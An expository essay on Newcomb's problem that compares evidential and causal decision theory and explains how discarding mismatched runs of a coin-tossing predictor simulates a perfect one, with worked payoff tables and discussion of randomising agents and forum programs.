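# Simulating a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem by discarding the runs it gets wrong

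## Newcomb's problem and the predictor it needs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. A highly reliable predictor forecasts which of two options an agent will pick and sets the prizes according to that forecast. The agent must then pick, and two familiar principles of rational choice lead to opposite answers. According to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, stated the problem in 1960. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

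Nozick returned to the problem in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a Scientific American column that Martin Gardner turned over to him so he could answer readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and five proposed some form of cheating. The other 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that such a predictor could not exist.

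### The game

The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. Under Nozick's rules, it also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by some random event. Nobody can alter the contents afterwards. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast.

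| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The forecast and the choice match in the top left and bottom right cells. A perfect predictor's forecast is certain to match the choice, so only those two cells can occur. Nozick required slightly less than this, a predictor whose forecast is almost certainly correct. His agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, which has been right about many people in many situations.

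### Two calculations

The case for one box rests on conditional probability. The probability of a state S conditional on an act or event A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Somebody draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first toss lands heads about 500 times, and in about 410 of those cases the second toss lands heads as well. The probability of heads on the second toss, conditional on heads on the first, is 0.82, although the second toss lands heads only half the time over all the repetitions. The first toss is evidence of which coin was drawn, but it has no effect on the second toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a similar example,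 a coin of unknown bias, to distinguish what an event indicates from what it causes, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on that distinction.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the predictor's accuracy and defines it as a conditional probability: the probability that the forecast is one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and likewise the probability that it is two-boxing given that the agent two-boxes. With R at 0.99 the expected payoffs, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, are:

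One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, conditional on the agent doing it. An agent who follows EDT takes one box.

The case for two boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in place. Either the million is in the opaque box or it is not, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An act that does better in every state dominates its rival, and it seems irrational to choose the rival. Causal decision theory (CDT) turns this into an expected payoff too. Under CDT an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected payoff, and since neither act has any effect on the forecast, both calculations use the same probability, s, that the million is already there:

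One-boxing: s × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: s × $1,001,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever s is, so the agent need not know how likely the million is.

Both theories tell an agent to maximise expected payoff. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they differ in how the states of the world must be independent of the acts, which is probabilistically for EDT and causally for CDT. Nozick showed Gardner's readers why this matters by drawing up the payoffs twice. Two-boxing dominates when the columns are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", but not when they are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". In the second table, one-boxing pays more if the forecast is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000), and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against nothing). One could therefore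 hold that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that otherwise one should calculate with conditional probabilities.

Nozick had formulated that rule himself in 1969 and then rejected it. In his counterexample, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its carriers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but he reasons that choosing one would be a sign that he has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player to avoid the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is. But he added that anyone who offers a clear parallel for a difficult case must also explain why the difficult case is less clear.

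One-boxers mostly reply that people who take one box leave richer. Defenders of CDT accept this and answer that the game rewards irrationality. Some one-boxers think a perfect predictor would settle the dispute, because the agent could then only get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, citing Howard Sobel, rejects this because an agent who one-boxes is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both. So even if a programmer could build a perfect predictor, the two sides would still disagree.

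### How accurate the predictor must be

EDT favours one box well short of perfection. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000. Collecting the R terms gives R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had worked out this figure themselves. It applies to an agent who values each extra dollar equally, and it is this close to one half only because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. In general, the threshold is one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one, so with $500,000 in the transparent box it would be 0.75.

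A predictor may be more accurate with one kind of agent than the other. If r₁ is its accuracy with agents who take one box and r₂ is its accuracy with agents who take both, the same algebra shows that EDT recommends one box when r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. A predictor can have a high overall score and still fail this condition. Suppose 99 people in 100 take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, so the sum is only 1. The million is always there, and an agent who knows this takes both boxes even under EDT. Neal discusses Levi, who in 1975 read "highly accurate" as a high overall score and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution. Neal's own definition rules out such a predictor by requiring the same accuracy for both kinds of agent.

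### The programmer's difficulty

Anyone who wants to settle Newcomb's problem by simulation has to write the predictor, and both obvious ways of doing so seem to go wrong.

One way is to make the forecast independent of the choice, for instance by tossing a coin. Let q be the guess rate, the probability that a predictor who knows nothing about the agent forecasts one-boxing. Then r₁ = q and r₂ = 1 − q, so they sum to 1 whatever q is. This is 0.001 below the threshold for one-boxing, so two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers. With a fair coin, two-boxers average $501,000 and one-boxers $500,000. But the predictor is then wrong half the time, which is too often for the game to count as Newcomb's problem.

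The other way is to let the agent choose first, then copy that choice as the forecast and fill the box to match. Every forecast is then right, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But the choice now controls the contents of the box, which two-boxers deny happens in Newcomb's problem, and the programmer has already settled which choice earns more. Making the copy accurate only 99% of the time changes the average payoffs but doesn't answer this objection.

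One programmer described on an online forum a simulation of Newcomb's problem that supported taking one box. The programmer worried that the code assumed this result, but could not see how to write a version that supported taking both, because separating the prediction from the choice made the predictor less accurate and so broke the premise. One reply was that no simulation can support two-boxing and keep to the problem's conditions, since the predictor would have to be barely better than chance. Another reply was that the word "support" caused the confusion. A program can easily include an agent who takes both boxes, but that agent collects $1,000, while an agent who takes one box under the same rules collects $1,000,000.

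Those replies are too quick, because one set of results can yield either verdict. Take 10,000 runs with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, half of them with agents who take one box and half with agents who take both:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 4,950 runs | 50 runs | $990,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | 50 runs | 4,950 runs | $11,000 |

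One-boxing earns $979,000 more on average when the rows are compared, but within either column, where the forecast is fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. The forum post *Using code for Newcomb's problem* questions the column comparison, partly because the groups differ so much in size. Size alone is a weak objection, since every run in a cell pays the same amount and fifty runs show it as well as five thousand. The post's more serious objection is that nobody has shown that holding the forecast fixed is legitimate. Two-boxers, in turn, object to the row comparison. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, argued that one-boxers compare the average takings of two groups of people instead of the alternatives open to one person. Those group averages are what a simulation reports when it prints the average for each act.

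Wolpert and Benford formalize the programmer's dilemma. Their one-boxer assumes that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, while the agent fixes only how likely each choice is. Their two-boxer assumes that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast outright, while the agent fixes a probability of one-boxing that is the same whatever the forecast was. These are different games, and in general they cannot both be played at once. Suppose forecasts match choices with some fixed probability above one half, and the agent sometimes takes one box and sometimes both. Then forecasts of one-boxing must be more common among the one-boxing runs than among the others, so choice and forecast cannot be independent unless the agent always makes the same choice. This argument doesn't require a perfect predictor, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red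 herring.

Neal objects that the two-boxer's game, as described, discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill. The objection seems right. A defender of CDT needs only that the choice does not cause the forecast, and the two can still be statistically dependent. In the coin example, the two tosses were correlated without either causing the other, because both depended on which coin came out of the bag. A faithful program would make the forecast first, uninfluenced by the later choice, and the forecast would still match that choice.

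Getting that agreement is hard. A predictor could learn from the agent's record, say by setting the probability of one-boxing at (earlier one-boxing games + 1) / (earlier games + 2), which gives 10/11 after nine games of one-boxing in a row. But each choice then affects what the boxes contain in later games, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to build up a record of one-boxing. Neal's conditions exclude this by having the agent care only about the money from a single game. A predictor that relies on a promise is less reliable still, because the agent can promise to take one box and then take both. No forecasting program works on every agent, since an agent that can run the program on itself can then do the opposite. Wolpert and Benford cite a general proof that any prediction algorithm fails on at least one task. Neal sees no way to achieve near-perfect accuracy except by simulating the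 participant's thoughts, and Aaronson had likewise argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that a reliable predictor must run a copy of the agent.

The proposed solution is to run the game many times with a weak or random predictor, which makes each forecast before the choice and without access to it, and to count only the runs in which the forecast matches the choice. The predictor is always right in these runs, even though the program never copies the choice into the forecast.

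## How runs are generated, compared and discarded

The method has no settled name. The forum discussion *Simulating Problems* contains an outline of it, and a full version takes six steps:

1. Draw the forecast at random. It is one-boxing with probability q (the guess rate) and two-boxing with probability 1 − q. Fill the opaque box accordingly.
2. Run the agent without showing it the forecast, and record its choice.
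3. Pay the agent what the payoff table gives for that forecast and that choice.
4. Compare the forecast with the choice.
5. If they match, keep the run as a counted run. If they do not, discard it.
6. After many runs, average the payoffs of the counted runs in which the agent took one box. Do the same, separately, for those in which it took both.

The agent's choice in step 2 cannot change what step 1 put in the box, so the program follows the order of events in Newcomb's problem. The agent must not see the forecast, because it could then follow the forecast and have every run kept, or defy it and have every run discarded. The choice rate, p, is the probability that the agent takes one box. It can represent the share of one-boxers in a mixed population or how often a single randomising agent takes one box, and the arithmetic is the same.

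Statisticians call this kind of procedure rejection sampling. A program draws cases from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards those that fail a test, so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. To pick a random point inside a circle, for example, it can pick random points in the surrounding square and discard the roughly 21% that land outside the circle. The Newcomb program samples games with a coin-tossing predictor to get the distribution of games with a perfect one. Physicists call the same operation postselection when they keep only the experimental trials that ended in a certain way. Their term makes it clearer that the selection happens after the agent has chosen.

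Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through Newcomb's problem this way by hand. Their language has an instruction, OBSERVE, that deletes every case that fails a stated condition. They model the forecast and the choice as two fair coin tosses, which gives four cases, each with probability 1/4. Deleting the two cases in which the forecast and the choice differ leaves a total probability of 1/2, which they call the validity. Dividing by it gives each remaining case a probability of 1/2. In a simulation, the validity is the share of runs that are kept.

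Their treatment of the Monty Hall problem shows why the steps before the deletion matter. A player picks the middle of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is and avoids it, opens one of the two doors the player didn't pick. Out of 3,000 games, the host opens the left door in about 1,500. The car is behind the middle door in 500 of these and behind the right door in 1,000, so the player should switch. Now suppose that the host slips and opens the left door by accident in all 3,000 games. Deleting the 1,000 games in which this reveals the car leaves 1,000 with the car behind the middle door and 1,000 with it behind the right door, so switching gains nothing. The player sees an open left door and a goat in both versions, but the probabilities differ because the games came about differently. One can also ask how a set of runs came about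 when every forecast in it was right.

### An example with 10,000 runs

If p and q are both 0.5, each combination of forecast and choice has a probability of 0.25, so each occurs in about 2,500 of 10,000 runs.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Average, all runs | Average, counted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 2,500 runs at $1,000,000 (counted) | 2,500 runs at $0 (discarded) | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
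| Agent two-boxes | 2,500 runs at $1,001,000 (discarded) | 2,500 runs at $1,000 (counted) | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Over all 10,000 runs, two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers, as they must when the forecast is a coin toss. Over the 5,000 counted runs, one-boxers average $999,000 more than two-boxers. The payoffs are the same in both comparisons, but step 5 removed the one-boxers' worst results and the two-boxers' best ones from the second.

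If the program instead kept only the mismatches, one-boxers would average nothing and two-boxers $1,001,000. In the forum thread *Newcomb's paradox simulation*, a programmer asked how to write a simulation that favours two boxes. One respondent said that one would have to "p-hack" the result (select data until they give the answer one wants) by ignoring the agents whom the predictor had forecast better. Keeping only the matches also selects data, but in favour of one-boxing. The defence is that Newcomb's problem stipulates a predictor who is right, and no version of it stipulates one who is always wrong. That justifies the choice of filter, but leaves open whether a filtered coin toss can stand in for a prediction.

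### The share of runs that count

The forecast and the choice are independent before the discard, so the probability of each cell is a product. The agent takes one box and the forecast agrees with probability pq. The agent takes both and the forecast agrees with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The share of runs that count is therefore

P(match) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the share of one-boxers among the counted runs is

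P(one-boxing | match) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The second formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of one-boxing among the counted runs are p/(1 − p) multiplied by q/(1 − q), which means the odds in the population times the odds in the forecasts. These are the expected numbers for 10,000 runs:

| p | q | Counted runs | One-boxing runs among them | Average, one-boxing | Average, two-boxing |
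|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,500 (70%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8,200 | 8,100 (99%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,800 | 900 (50%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A fair coin (q = 0.5) always keeps half the runs and leaves the mix of agents unchanged. Any other guess rate increases the share of counted runs in which the agent makes the choice that the predictor forecasts more often. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, nine counted runs in ten are one-boxing runs, although only half the agents took one box. Discarding runs is practical because the predictor has only one two-way choice to forecast. A fair coin would forecast ten such choices in a row correctly in only one run in 1,024.

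The last two columns never change, and the reason is short. With N runs, about pqN are counted one-boxing runs. Each of them pays $1,000,000, because the agent took one box and the forecast was one-boxing. Their average is

(pqN × $1,000,000) / pqN = $1,000,000

and p, q and N all cancel. The factor (1 − p)(1 − q)N cancels from the two-boxers' average in the same way and leaves $1,000. So for every p and q strictly between 0 and 1, the two averages are the top left and bottom right entries of the payoff table, and anyone can read them off before running the program. This also limits what the output can prove. One-boxers and two-boxers already accept the payoff table, so a program that is bound to print two of its entries gives neither side any new information about them.

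The average over all the counted runs together does depend on p and q, because it mostly measures how common one-boxers are among those runs. It is $500,500 when both are 0.5 and about $987,800 when both are 0.9, because one-boxers then make up nearly all of the counted runs.

Discarding runs also connects the two games that Wolpert and Benford distinguish. Choice and forecast are independent across all the runs, as their two-boxer assumes, but the forecast's accuracy is fixed at 1 in the counted runs, as their one-boxer's game allows. Wolpert and Benford prove that these two assumptions generally conflict, and the program is consistent with that proof because each assumption holds for a different set of runs.

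### Empty cells

The cancellation fails when a cell has no runs. If p is 1, the agent never takes both boxes, so there is no two-boxing payoff to average. If q is 1, the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, so the program discards every run in which the agent took both. If p is 1 and q is 0, the forecast is always wrong and the program discards every run. In each case, calculating the missing average means dividing zero by zero.

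A cell with a positive probability can also end up empty by chance. Suppose p and q are both 0.01. Each run then has a probability of 0.0001 of being a counted one-boxing run, so 10,000 runs contain one on average, and the probability that they contain none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. More runs make an empty cell less likely, unless the cell's probability is exactly zero.

The mathematical treatments make an exception for such cases. Di Lavore and colleagues define rescaling so that it returns a separate symbol instead of a distribution when nothing survives the deletions. Wolpert and Benford apply their accuracy condition only to choices with a probability above zero. A program should do something similar and print the number of runs beside each average. It should never print zero for a missing average, because that would report that two-boxers earn nothing when no two-boxers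 were counted.

*Using code for Newcomb's problem* treats a missing result as a sign that holding the forecast fixed is illegitimate. Its program compared one-boxers with two-boxers when both were predicted to one-box. With 100,000 agents of each kind and an accuracy of 0.9999999999, the expected number of two-boxers wrongly predicted to one-box was 0.00001, and the program printed NaN, for "not a number". This is weak evidence, because the program had merely run too few games to produce a mistake, and the payoff table still gives $1,001,000 to a two-boxer who is predicted to one-box. By contrast, the discarding method removes both kinds of wrongly predicted run however many games it plays, so nobody can use the counted runs to compare the two acts under the same forecast.

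### Imperfect predictors

A programmer can imitate a predictor that makes mistakes by keeping some of the mismatched runs. Let q be 0.5, keep every match, and keep each mismatch with probability k. For either choice, matches and mismatches were equally common before the discard. The share of correct forecasts among the runs that remain is therefore

1 / (1 + k)

Setting this equal to R, the accuracy the programmer wants, gives k = (1 − R)/R. For a perfect predictor, k = 0. For one that guesses by coin toss, R = 0.5 and k = 1, so the program discards no runs.

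For R = 0.9, k is 1/9. Out of the 10,000 runs in the example, the program keeps all 5,000 matches and about 556 mismatches, half of them for each choice. The averages are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

These are the expected payoffs that EDT assigns to the two acts at this accuracy, because the program, like EDT, averages the payoffs separately for each act.

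Discarding very few runs is enough to change which act comes out ahead. At R = 0.5005, where EDT is indifferent between the acts, k is about 0.998. The program drops ten of the 10,000 runs, five from each mismatched cell, which eliminates the two-boxers' lead of $1,000. The five discarded two-boxing runs had each paid $1,001,000, and the five discarded one-boxing runs had paid nothing.

These averages vary by chance from one batch of runs to the next, unlike those for a perfect predictor. With about 2,778 remaining runs for each choice and R = 0.9, the one-boxers' average typically differs from $900,000 by between $5,000 and $6,000. Neal allows for a similar imprecision by requiring only that the accuracy be within a small margin of R, so that an experiment that could actually be run can qualify as a Newcomb problem.

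q has to be 0.5 here because Neal requires the accuracy to be the same for both kinds of agent. Suppose q is 0.9 and the program still keeps one mismatch in nine. The forecast is then right in about 98.8% of the remaining runs for one-boxers, but only 50% for two-boxers. One-boxers average about $988,000 and two-boxers $501,000, so the program no longer simulates the intended game. Using separate rates for the two kinds of mismatch fixes this. With q and R both at 0.9, the program should keep every mismatched one-boxing run and one in 81 of the mismatched two-boxing runs. If q is higher than R, the program must also discard some of the matched one-boxing runs.

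Di Lavore and colleagues build an 80% predictor by keeping 4/5 of matches and 1/5 of mismatches. Only the ratio of these rates affects the averages. Keeping every match and a quarter of mismatches gives the same four-to-one ratio and keeps five-eighths of the runs instead of half.

*Newcomb's paradox*, an exercise on the website of the University of Toronto's computer science department, gets the same results without discarding any runs. Its program sets the forecast by a fair coin and fixes the player's choice. It multiplies the probability of each case by the predictor's accuracy if the forecast matches the choice, and by one minus the accuracy if it does not, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The solution works through each choice separately, so the calculation does not use the choice rate.

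In the exercise, however, the coin represents the player's ignorance. The predictor has some method that the player does not know, "so to the player it looks random", and the weights represent what the player knows about the predictor's reliability. In the discarding program, the coin is the predictor's actual method, and the remaining runs are accurate only because the programmer chose which ones to keep.

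### Programs in forum discussions

Not every forum program for Newcomb's problem discards runs. The one in *Using code for Newcomb's problem* determines at random whether the forecast for each agent was right, at a fixed accuracy, and pays out accordingly. It uses every run, but the forecast follows from the agent's choice and that random draw, so nothing in the code represents a predictor acting before the agent chooses.

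That program's final comparison also differs from step 6. It pairs a random one-boxer with a random two-boxer and counts how often the one-boxer is richer. This happens only if both forecasts were right, which has probability R², so the one-boxer is richer in most pairs once R is above about 0.71. The author proposed this as the real threshold for taking one box, in place of 0.5005. A critic in the same thread tested the idea with $1,001 in the opaque box, $1,000 in the transparent one and an accuracy of 75%. The one-boxer is then richer in 56% of pairs, but only by $1, while two-boxers average about $1,250 and one-boxers about $751. The critic was right that an agent cannot decide what to choose from a comparison that ignores the size of the payoffs.

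Other forum users suggested a predictor that learns. One reply in *Newcomb's paradox simulation* proposed basing the predictor's estimate on the agent's earlier rounds. The estimate settles at the rate at which the agent takes one box, so q in effect equals p, and the forecast matches the choice in p² + (1 − p)² of rounds. That is 82% for an agent that takes one box nine times in ten and 50% for one that tosses a fair coin. Once the estimate has settled, forecast and choice are independent within a single agent's rounds, so the rounds in which it takes both boxes still pay $1,000 more on average. But agents that take one box more often earn more overall. The agent that does so nine times in ten averages $900,100 a round, and one that does so one time in ten averages $100,900.

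The same reply described a more elaborate version, in which the agent draws a number between 0 and 1 each round and takes both boxes if it falls below a fixed cutoff. The predictor also sees the number and has to estimate the cutoff. Its forecast is wrong only when the number lies between the true cutoff and the estimate, so an estimate off by 0.01 makes it wrong in 1% of rounds. This predictor can become almost perfect without discarding any runs, but only against agents that follow this rule and let it see the number.

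The opening post of *Simulating Problems* replaced the predictor with a hidden coin toss and repeated the game until the toss matched the agent's decision, paying nothing for mismatches. With a fair coin, this gives the same averages and the same mix of agents as discarding. The mix differs if the coin is biased and agents never change their minds. If the coin predicts one-boxing with probability q = 0.9, a one-boxer needs 1.1 tosses on average and a two-boxer needs ten, but each agent ends up with one counted game, so a population that is half one-boxers stays that way. Under the discarding rule, nine in ten counted runs would be one-boxing runs. If q is 1, a two-boxer's game never ends.

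Withholding the payoff until there is a match also changes what the agent's choice can cause. An agent that keeps taking one box is certain to finish with $1,000,000, because the program discards every toss that would have left the box empty. The post therefore said that a CDT agent who knew about the repetition would take one box. Under the six-step procedure, the agent gets one toss and collects its result, and its choice affects only whether the run enters the averages.

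A commenter asked how human players could forget that the predictor had been wrong on an earlier attempt. The poster replied that one could run several instances at once with several agents, rather than one after another, and count only those in which the prediction matched the decision. The poster added that the agents need not be identical people, as long as their decision-making process is identical and deterministic.

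## Agents that always choose the same way and agents that randomise

The poster's condition that the decision process be deterministic makes the discarding method much easier to justify. A deterministic agent makes the same choice whenever it gets the same input. If it could read the run number or the computer's clock, its input would vary, and it might take one box in some runs and both in others.

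### Deterministic agents

Suppose a deterministic agent takes one box and the guess rate, q, is 0.3. Over 10,000 runs, the program forecasts one-boxing about 3,000 times and two-boxing about 7,000 times. It keeps only the runs where the forecast matches the choice, so it keeps the roughly 3,000 runs with a one-boxing forecast, and each pays $1,000,000. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the program keeps the other 7,000 or so runs, and each pays $1,000.

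A perfect predictor playing against the first agent would forecast one-boxing every time, so the forecast and the choice would both be one-boxing in every game, as they are in the counted runs. With the second agent, both would always be two-boxing, again as in the counted runs. Somebody who saw only the forecasts, choices and payoffs could not tell whether the forecasts came from a perfect predictor or from coin flips with the wrong ones discarded.

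The guess rate affects only how many runs are kept. At q = 0.01, about 100 of the one-boxer's runs are kept instead of 3,000, but they contain the same forecast, choice and payoff. The equivalence fails only if no runs are kept, which happens when q is 0 against a one-boxer or 1 against a two-boxer. It applies to one agent at a time, because in a mixed population the guess rate affects which agents supply most of the kept runs.

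A deterministic agent's choice rate, p, is either 0 or 1, so its runs can produce only one of the two averages. To compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, the programmer has to run two different programs or give one program two different inputs.

Some agents that seem to randomise are deterministic. Neal imagines a person who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person may not know the answer before working it out, but every rerun would give the same one. A pseudorandom number generator also produces the same numbers each time it starts from the same seed. An agent counts as randomising here only if its choice can differ between runs that start identically.

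### Randomising agents

Now let the agent toss a fair coin to decide, so that p is 0.5. The average over all its counted runs depends on the guess rate:

| Guess rate (q) | One-boxing share of counted runs | Average counted run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | $100,900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | 90% | $900,100 |

The agent tosses the same coin in all three rows, and the odds of one-boxing among its counted runs equal the odds of one-boxing in the forecasts. A reader who took the last row as a measure of the agent would wrongly conclude that it nearly always takes one box.

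A perfect predictor that could foresee each toss would predict one-boxing half the time against this agent, and the agent would average $500,500. Of the three guess rates, only 0.5 reproduces that average. Guessing with a fair coin also works for any other agent that randomises, because discarding the wrong guesses then leaves the mix of choices unchanged. With a biased coin, the programmer can restore the mix by also discarding some of the matches, which are the runs where the guess was right. At q = 0.9, the programmer can do this by keeping every two-boxing match and one in nine one-boxing matches, but this leaves only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, compared with 5,000 for a fair coin.

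Setting q equal to p makes the filter apply the agent's tendency twice, even though that choice of q might seem more realistic, since a good predictor would know how often the agent takes one box. If p and q are both 0.75, one-boxing makes up 90% of the counted runs, and the average payoff is $900,100. It would be $750,250 with a predictor who foresaw the coin.

Evaluating one act at a time avoids the problem. The program in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) does this with two filters. One keeps the cases in which the action equals the prediction, and the other keeps those in which the action equals the act under evaluation. The second filter makes the guess rate irrelevant, as long as some cases survive, and the program recommends one-boxing. But it compares only the two acts and does not evaluate a policy such as taking one box three times in four, which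 a randomiser would need to assess.

### Three rules for predicting a randomiser

"Perfect predictor" has no obvious meaning if the agent randomises and the predictor cannot foresee the result, even if it knows p exactly. Three rules for filling the box in this case give very different payoffs.

Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for a randomiser covers only conscious randomising, such as flipping a coin or letting the choice depend on whether the next object one sees is blue. A randomiser the predictor has identified gets nothing if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so if it takes one box with probability p, it averages (1 − p) × $1,000. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated. He compares it to leaving the box empty if the participant uses logarithms while deliberating, and points out that people commonly randomise in games. The rule does have a purpose, which is to stop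 agents from escaping the dilemma, but it does so by penalising them for how they choose, whereas everywhere else in the problem the prize depends only on the predicted choice.

Aaronson has the predictor fill the box with probability p. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, gives the same rule in answer to a student who asked why one can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. The agent's coin and the predictor's are independent, so the expected payoff is

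p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000

The fourth case, an empty box and an agent who takes only that box, pays nothing. The expression simplifies to

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

This is highest at p = 1, so EDT recommends always taking one box. CDT treats the probability that the box is full as already settled, and recommends p = 0. As Neal observes, the two theories still conflict under this rule, but the predictor's accuracy can fall as low as one half. The learning predictor from the forum discussions ends up following this rule, because its forecasts settle at the rate at which the agent takes one box.

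The third rule is to forecast whichever act is more likely. Neal mentions a matching standard of accuracy, which counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct if p is at least 1/2 and a forecast of two-boxing as correct if p is at most 1/2. If p is above 1/2, the box always contains the million, and the agent averages $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. If p is below 1/2, the box is always empty, and the agent averages (1 − p) × $1,000.

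| Choice rate (p) | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Likelier act | Counted runs, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $750,250 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250,750 | $750 | $250,750 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The rules are equivalent for deterministic agents but differ for agents that randomise. Discarding with a fair coin gives the same average payoffs as Aaronson's rule, but the games are different. Aaronson's predictor is often wrong, so some agents leave with nothing or with $1,001,000. Neither outcome occurs in the runs that are counted after discarding.

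### The agent in *Cheating Omega*

Only the likelier-act rule lets a randomiser earn more than a committed one-boxer. The forum essay *Cheating Omega* relies on this. Omega is the usual name for the predictor in online discussions. The essay's narrator commits to flipping two quantum coins after Omega has filled the boxes, then taking both boxes if both coins land tails and one box otherwise. Omega cannot foresee the flips, so the narrator expects it to forecast one-boxing, which has a 75% chance of being right. If it does, three of the four equally likely outcomes pay $1,000,000 and the fourth pays $1,001,000, so the average is $1,000,250.

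The extra $250 comes from the transparent box, whose $1,000 the narrator collects a quarter of the time. Moving p closer to one half raises the gain towards $500. The narrator still gains when the predictor makes mistakes. If Omega reverses its forecast one time in a hundred, the narrator averages $990,250, compared with $990,000 for a committed one-boxer.

The essay gives the two-boxer's average against a predictor that tosses a coin as $500,500. The correct figure is $501,000, so the essay halves the two-boxer's $1,000 lead over the one-boxer. Correcting this undermines the essay's claim that "given quantum dice, Newcomb's problem is not Newcomblike". That claim relies on a randomiser gaining as much over one-boxing against a good predictor as a two-boxer gains against a coin, but the randomiser gains at most half as much.

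The narrator's plan works only if the narrator is really going to obey the coin flips, and Neal's treatment of randomisers helps explain why. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is there, so they know the forecast will be right if they take one box and wrong if they take both. They would do better to ignore the coin and take both boxes, but a predictor who expected that would have left the box empty.

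Several commenters on the essay objected that Omega is right by definition and would foresee the flips too. The author replied that no physical predictor could foresee a quantum event. They are describing different predictors. If Omega foresees the flips, the narrator's average falls to $750,250. Another commenter proposed that Omega leave the box empty unless the agent takes one box with a probability above 99.95%. The agent could then gain at most 50 cents by randomising, because a threshold of t limits the gain to (1 − t) × $1,000.

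The essay ends with a fictional version of the discarding method. Omega admits that it makes its forecasts just by tossing a quantum coin, and destroys the universe whenever a forecast is wrong. The narrator lists eight outcomes, one for each combination of Omega's coin and the two flips, and deletes the four in which the universe ends. The remaining outcomes, three paying $1,000,000 and one paying $1,000, average $750,250, and the narrator takes one box.

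In 10,000 runs of the discarding program with a fair coin, this agent produces the following results:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 3,750 runs at $1,000,000 (counted) | 3,750 runs at $0 (discarded) |
| Agent two-boxes | 1,250 runs at $1,001,000 (discarded) | 1,250 runs at $1,000 (counted) |

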